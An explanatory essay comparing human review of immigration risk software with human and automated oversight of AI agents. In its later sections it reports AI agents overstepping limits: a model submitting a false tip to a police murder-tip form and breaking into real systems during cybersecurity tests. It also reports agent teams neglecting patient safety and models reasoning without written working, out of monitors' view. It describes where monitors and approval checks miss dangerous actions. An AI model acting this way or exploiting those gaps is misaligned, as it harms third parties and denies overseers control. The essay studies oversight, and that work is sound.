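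Two cases prove very little, though, and a sample of only overstayers cannot show how often managers are right. To measure that, the inspectors would also have needed to sample visas that managers had approved in the same way and whose holders went home on time. A department that told officials only about the visas they should have refused would have a similar problem, because the officials would never learn about good applicants they had turned away.

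Outcome tracking also depends on accurate records. For ICIBI's *An inspection of Home Office management of contact with migrants* (2026), inspectors took a random sample of 95 people whom the Home Office had recorded as being on immigration bail or as absconders. A quarter of those recorded as being on bail were not. The department's own evidence on the number of people on bail in 2024 ranged from about 120,000 to about 300,000. If the department doesn't know who is on bail, it can't reliably calculate how many of them comply. The inspectorate also asked for an analysis of the use and value of tagging foreign offenders, which the department would need to judge whether the software that recommends tags makes good recommendations.

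An immigration case can last for years, and the agency may have changed the tool by the time the outcomes are known. ICE went through 19 versions of the RCA's rules, so auditors might learn little about one version from the results of the version before it.

### What nobody can observe about detained people

Even perfect tracking covers only people who are free to abscond. If ICE detains a woman until her case ends, nobody can know whether she would have attended her hearings. The same is true of visa refusals. ICIBI notes in its report on overstayers that officials can see the problems some granted visas cause but can hardly prove what a refusal prevented. Inspectors therefore have to look for decisions that were too harsh, because these don't come to light by themselves as overly lenient ones do.

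Suppose that 1,000 people have a high flight risk level. ICE releases 35 of them, and 7 abscond. If ICE had released all 1,000, between 7 and 972 could have absconded, because the outcomes of the other 965 are unknown. Their rate may be higher than the 20% seen among those released, because officers presumably released the people who seemed most reliable. But if officers released people mainly because ICE had run out of beds, the 35 might be quite typical.

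Differences between supervisors can narrow this range. Suppose that cases go to supervisors by chance and each handles 1,000. A strict supervisor releases 20 people, of whom 2 abscond. A lenient one releases 100, of whom 14 abscond. The lenient supervisor released 80 more people and had 12 more absconders, so about 15% of the people on whom they differed absconded:

(14 - 2) / (100 - 20) = 15%

This method works only if the assignment is random and the lenient supervisor would release everyone the strict one would. It also provides no information about the 900 people neither would release. Where nearly all supervisors refuse release, as in New York, they differ too little for the method to be of much use.

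Immigration judges' decisions also provide evidence, because judges release some people whom ICE had decided to hold. If those people attend their hearings as reliably as the ones ICE released itself, ICE was probably too strict with them. The judges chose whom to release, so the result would not apply to the people they declined to release. An agency could learn most by releasing some borderline detainees at random, though it would have to defend that choice if one of them committed a serious crime.

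Auditors can also test much of the process without predicting anyone's behaviour. They can check facts, such as whether Ortega attended his appointment or whether a conviction falls under the mandatory detention law. An auditor with the statute could have found that ICE's programmers had wrongly included violations of protection orders. In 2015, DHS OIG pointed out that ICE did not evaluate how many people it kept in detention later won the right to stay, or how many detainees it had not considered vulnerable later needed specialised care. Winning a case does not prove that someone would have attended every hearing, but if a detainee needs specialised care a week after an officer recorded no illness, that suggests the screening failed. ICE can observe this because the person is in its custody.

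### Inspections in 2025 and 2026

Official inspectors have mostly examined other matters. DHS OIG's *Oversight Reviews of DHS Immigration Enforcement Programs and Operations* (2026) lists eight projects under way in February, and none names the RCA. They include reviews of expedited removal, of how DHS handles biometric and personal data, and of how its officers avoid arresting US citizens. By then, DHS had 86 AI uses deployed in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

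The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published two reports on immigration detention in November 2026. GAO's *Immigration Detention*, published on 5 November, covers changes to inspections of ICE's detention facilities. GAO's *Immigration Detention* (2026), published on 19 November, found that ICE had not fully assessed whether its expansion of detention was cost-effective. Both reports concern where ICE holds people and what it pays, rather than how officers decide whom to hold.

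GAO's 2023 audit of federal agencies' use of face recognition relied on policies, training records and interviews. Such evidence can show that an agency failed to train its staff, but measuring how many false matches trained staff would catch requires testing them with photographs.

In the UK, ICIBI published five reports in June 2026, including ones on overstayers, contact with migrants and administrative reviews. Another of the five, *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (2026), examined how border officers turn people away. ICIBI's plan for 2026–27 includes inspections of how the immigration system uses intelligence and whether it can learn lessons, either of which could cover IPIC.

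The American review of citizens' arrests may offer the best chance to measure how well reviewers perform, because inspectors can check citizenship afterwards. They could identify citizens whom agents detained, find out whether Mobile Fortify had matched any of them to someone else's record, and see what documents the agents disregarded. To calculate how often agents catch the app's errors, inspectors would also need to count the citizens whom the app misidentified but agents let go, and those encounters may have left no arrest record.

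## What the border evidence implies for overseeing more capable AI

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running commands and filling in web forms. Many agents ask the user for permission before they act, so the user reviews a machine's proposals much as an immigration caseworker does. ICE officers have worked with software recommendations since 2012, and their records show several ways such review can fail. Research on people supervising agents is newer, and some of it comes from companies that sell agents, but it shows several of the same failures.

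### Whoever edits the recommendation sets policy

ICE released about half as many people after it removed the RCA's release recommendation in June 2017, even though its officers could still legally release people. The developer of an AI agent can change far more decisions with one edit to the agent's instructions or default settings.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example in which eight tutors at a German university spent three months reviewing conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. In week 9, the researchers condensed the tutors' comments into new instructions for the assistant, mainly to explain less and give away less in its hints. The tutors did not decide which of their comments became instructions, or when.

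A larger example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began moving users on several paid plans to an "auto mode", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so users no longer have to approve actions one by one. Users can switch back, just as ICE officers could still release people. If most users keep the default, Anthropic's definition of a risky action will determine what is blocked in most cases. Anthropic did announce the change and its reasons a week ahead, the kind of openness Hausman wanted from ICE.

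Reviewers' decisions can also change the system they review. ICE rewrote the RCA's rules to match what its officers were already deciding. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns of a similar loop in AI training. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, training then rewards confident summaries. The paper presents this as a risk and does not show it happening. The RCA's history makes it more believable, because ICE also treated agreement with its officers as a measure of quality. But ICE made its changes deliberately, whereas training could have this effect without anyone intending it.

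### When approving is easier than refusing

Home Office caseworkers have to explain their decision when they reject an IPIC recommendation, but not when they accept one. Permission requests from an AI agent also make approving easier than refusing. Approving takes one keystroke and lets the work continue, while refusing interrupts a task the user wants finished. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that the person who approves an action should not be the one who benefits from it.

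Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests switched off. ICE took a similar shortcut when it made the RCA's detention decisions automatic in expedited removal.

These figures are weak evidence that the effort of refusing explains the high approval rate, since most commands are probably harmless and users should approve them. A better clue is that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, when a refusal wastes little work and one decision covers many later actions. However, users may also reject a safe plan to change a detail they don't like.

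### Testing reviewers with known errors

Like ICE's override rates, an approval rate of 97% doesn't show whether people refuse the right things. Anthropic has tested this by planting errors.

The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the automated check blocked 89% of them. The full breakdown follows from Anthropic's counts:

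| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the human and the automated check would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the automated check alone.

Anthropic was promoting the feature that won this comparison, and the test favoured it in some ways. The testers were not working on their own projects, so mistakes had no consequences for them. The commands were also obviously dangerous, the kind the check is designed to catch. A person may do better than the check on a command that is harmless in general but wrong for a particular project. Anthropic also did not report how often the check blocks safe commands, so readers cannot tell how much useful work it prevents.

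Even so, 13.6% is a low catch rate for obvious errors, and it fell during long sessions. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Refusing presumably took the same effort throughout, so habit or fatigue more likely caused the decline. Alternatively, testers who clicked through quickly may have got through more requests, in which case the later figure describes less careful people.

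The drug industry is considering a stricter rule. Under *VITAL*, a framework for using AI agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a company first rates the risk of a use without counting any safeguards. It then treats human review as one safeguard among others and has to validate it as part of the workflow. With ELITE, DHS instead counted officers' review as a reason to require fewer safeguards.

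### What long supervision does to the supervisor

Mitchell and her co-authors argue that months of supervising agents damage a supervisor's skill as well as attention, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and so is less prepared to step in when it fails.

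The position paper draws on earlier studies and on programmers' accounts of losing touch with the code they review. It addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Its reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect the job to be harder, but it doesn't prove that people cannot learn it. The border evidence supports the more modest claim that practice did not make passport officers better reviewers. Those with long service matched faces no better than new ones, though there was no sign that practice had made them worse.

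Mitchell and her co-authors propose regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors, with rest or retraining for reviewers who miss them. They acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and that a manager could use the results to judge performance.

The tutors in Germany had a different problem. They reviewed at least five conversations a week and found the work repetitive, but above all they could not tell whether their comments had any effect. One said that tutors "don't know whether it helps". The researchers used the comments to change the assistant only once. The tutors were also unsure what they were aiming for, and one noticed having marked something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another.

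New interface features helped in part. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to read, and a page for sharing odd examples gave them a sense of community, but they still doubted whether the work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for corrections that do not visibly reach the system or the people it affects. UK visa officials are in a similar position, because managers do not normally tell them when someone they approved overstays.

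The study had eight participants and low stakes, so it is weak evidence about other workplaces. It measured how tutors experienced the work, not how many mistakes they caught. It is still useful evidence about motive, which most oversight experiments don't cover because they last less than an hour.

### Mistakes that never reach a reviewer

Passenger analysts can dismiss a wrong hit but cannot notice a traveller the software failed to flag. The same gap can make people slower to discover an agent's mistakes, as happened in Philadelphia in 2026.

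On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a police website about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

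The spam label prevented harm, but it also kept the tip away from anyone who might have asked where it came from. Even a detective who carefully checked every forwarded tip would not have found it. Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the real-world impact of this and other kinds of unintended action as minimal. That seems fair for a tip that nobody read. But if the tip had passed the spam filter, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone warned them.

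*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, counts the investigation of incidents as one of three parts of AI oversight, alongside audits before deployment and monitoring during use. An investigation can only cover the records that investigators think to search. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had not covered, in which Claude also had internet access. These contained a fourth break-in, from January.

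Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding known cases is a useful test, but four is a small number. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time:

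0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search. Reading a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would give some independent evidence of what the first scan missed, though a sample would probably miss very rare incidents too.

### Oversight without an owner

In January 2017, ICE closed the office that oversaw the RCA process and gave the job to nobody else. Teams of AI agents can develop the same kind of gap. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all using the same model.

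In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating someone cost $4,000 and discharging them cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of:

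(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose. Teams put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught about 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than single agents did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for two less capable ones.

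Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They tested the finished product less often, and when they noticed it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

Several obvious remedies failed to close the gap reliably. These included having agents review one another's work, telling every programmer that they were responsible for safety, and requiring them to report concerns to the manager. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better, but how well it worked varied across models. The most reliable approach was to name a safety lead and have the manager give the whole team written safety requirements.

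The combination also worked best when agents built a news recommender, although Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and an agent that stays within its assigned task differs from an officer, who has a career and opinions. But the work was organised in a similar way at ICE, where each officer was responsible for their own cases and, for years, nobody was responsible for the tool.

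The experts whom Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed recommended that technical, business and governance staff share ownership of an AI system. This can work alongside a single safety lead if each group has its own named task and one person can act on the whole system. Telling everyone to look after safety is different, and it did not work for the agents. Gaube and colleagues also insist that an organisation must explicitly assign oversight to particular people, because it does not arise by itself.

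### Where the comparison fails

Once researchers had the RCA's rules, they could work out any person's score. Frontier models, the most capable available, have no table of points to disclose. Developers rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

That text is becoming less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

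In a test of solving maths problems without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). OpenAI researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable (Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*).

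Suppose an agent of this kind reviewed Luis Ortega's supervision and recommended an ankle monitor. It might give the missed appointment great weight without mentioning it, and his officer would then have no reason to look for the sign-in sheet. A lawsuit could force ICE to release the RCA's rules, but it couldn't force the release of reasoning the agent never wrote down.

A frontier model may also know more than its reviewer. To correct Ortega's score, his officer needed only one sheet of paper and did not have to be cleverer than the software. But someone reviewing a long proof or thousands of lines of code may be unable to judge it even with all the evidence. Some work is easier to check than to do; for example, a programmer can run tests on code she could not have written. However, Mitchell and her co-authors cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if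 it passed its tests.

Programmers who supervise AI agents also have different motives from ICE officers. Many officers favoured detention, whereas a programmer has no such preference about an agent's command and may lose her own files if she approves a bad one. ICE's override rates therefore cannot predict how carefully people will supervise agents. The findings about defaults, ownership and testing are a better guide because they depend less on what reviewers believe.

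### What is easier to check in AI

In some ways AI agents are easier to oversee than immigration decisions. An engineer can run a blocked command on a copy of the files and see what it would have destroyed, but nobody can observe whether a detained woman would have attended her hearing if released. Researchers can also repeat an agent's task under different conditions. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. ICE could not rerun the same cases in its New York office with and without the release recommendation.

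AI can also check more material than people can. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic, which would have taken one person more than 400 working years at five minutes each. Automated checks also do not get tired, and the one in Claude Code blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted.

A model may share blind spots with the model it checks, especially if one company trained both. Anthropic used Claude to review Claude's transcripts, and Srinivasan and colleagues used one Claude model to judge how responsibly others had behaved. A checker from another developer, or a set of planted errors, could reveal mistakes that both models miss.

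Rare targets are a problem for automated checks too. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. A check that catches 89% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones would stop about 9 dangerous commands and 100 safe ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked commands would read about 109 instead of 10,000 and could give each one far more attention. She would not see the tenth dangerous command unless she also reviewed a sample of the allowed commands, and even a sample of 1,000 would probably not include it.
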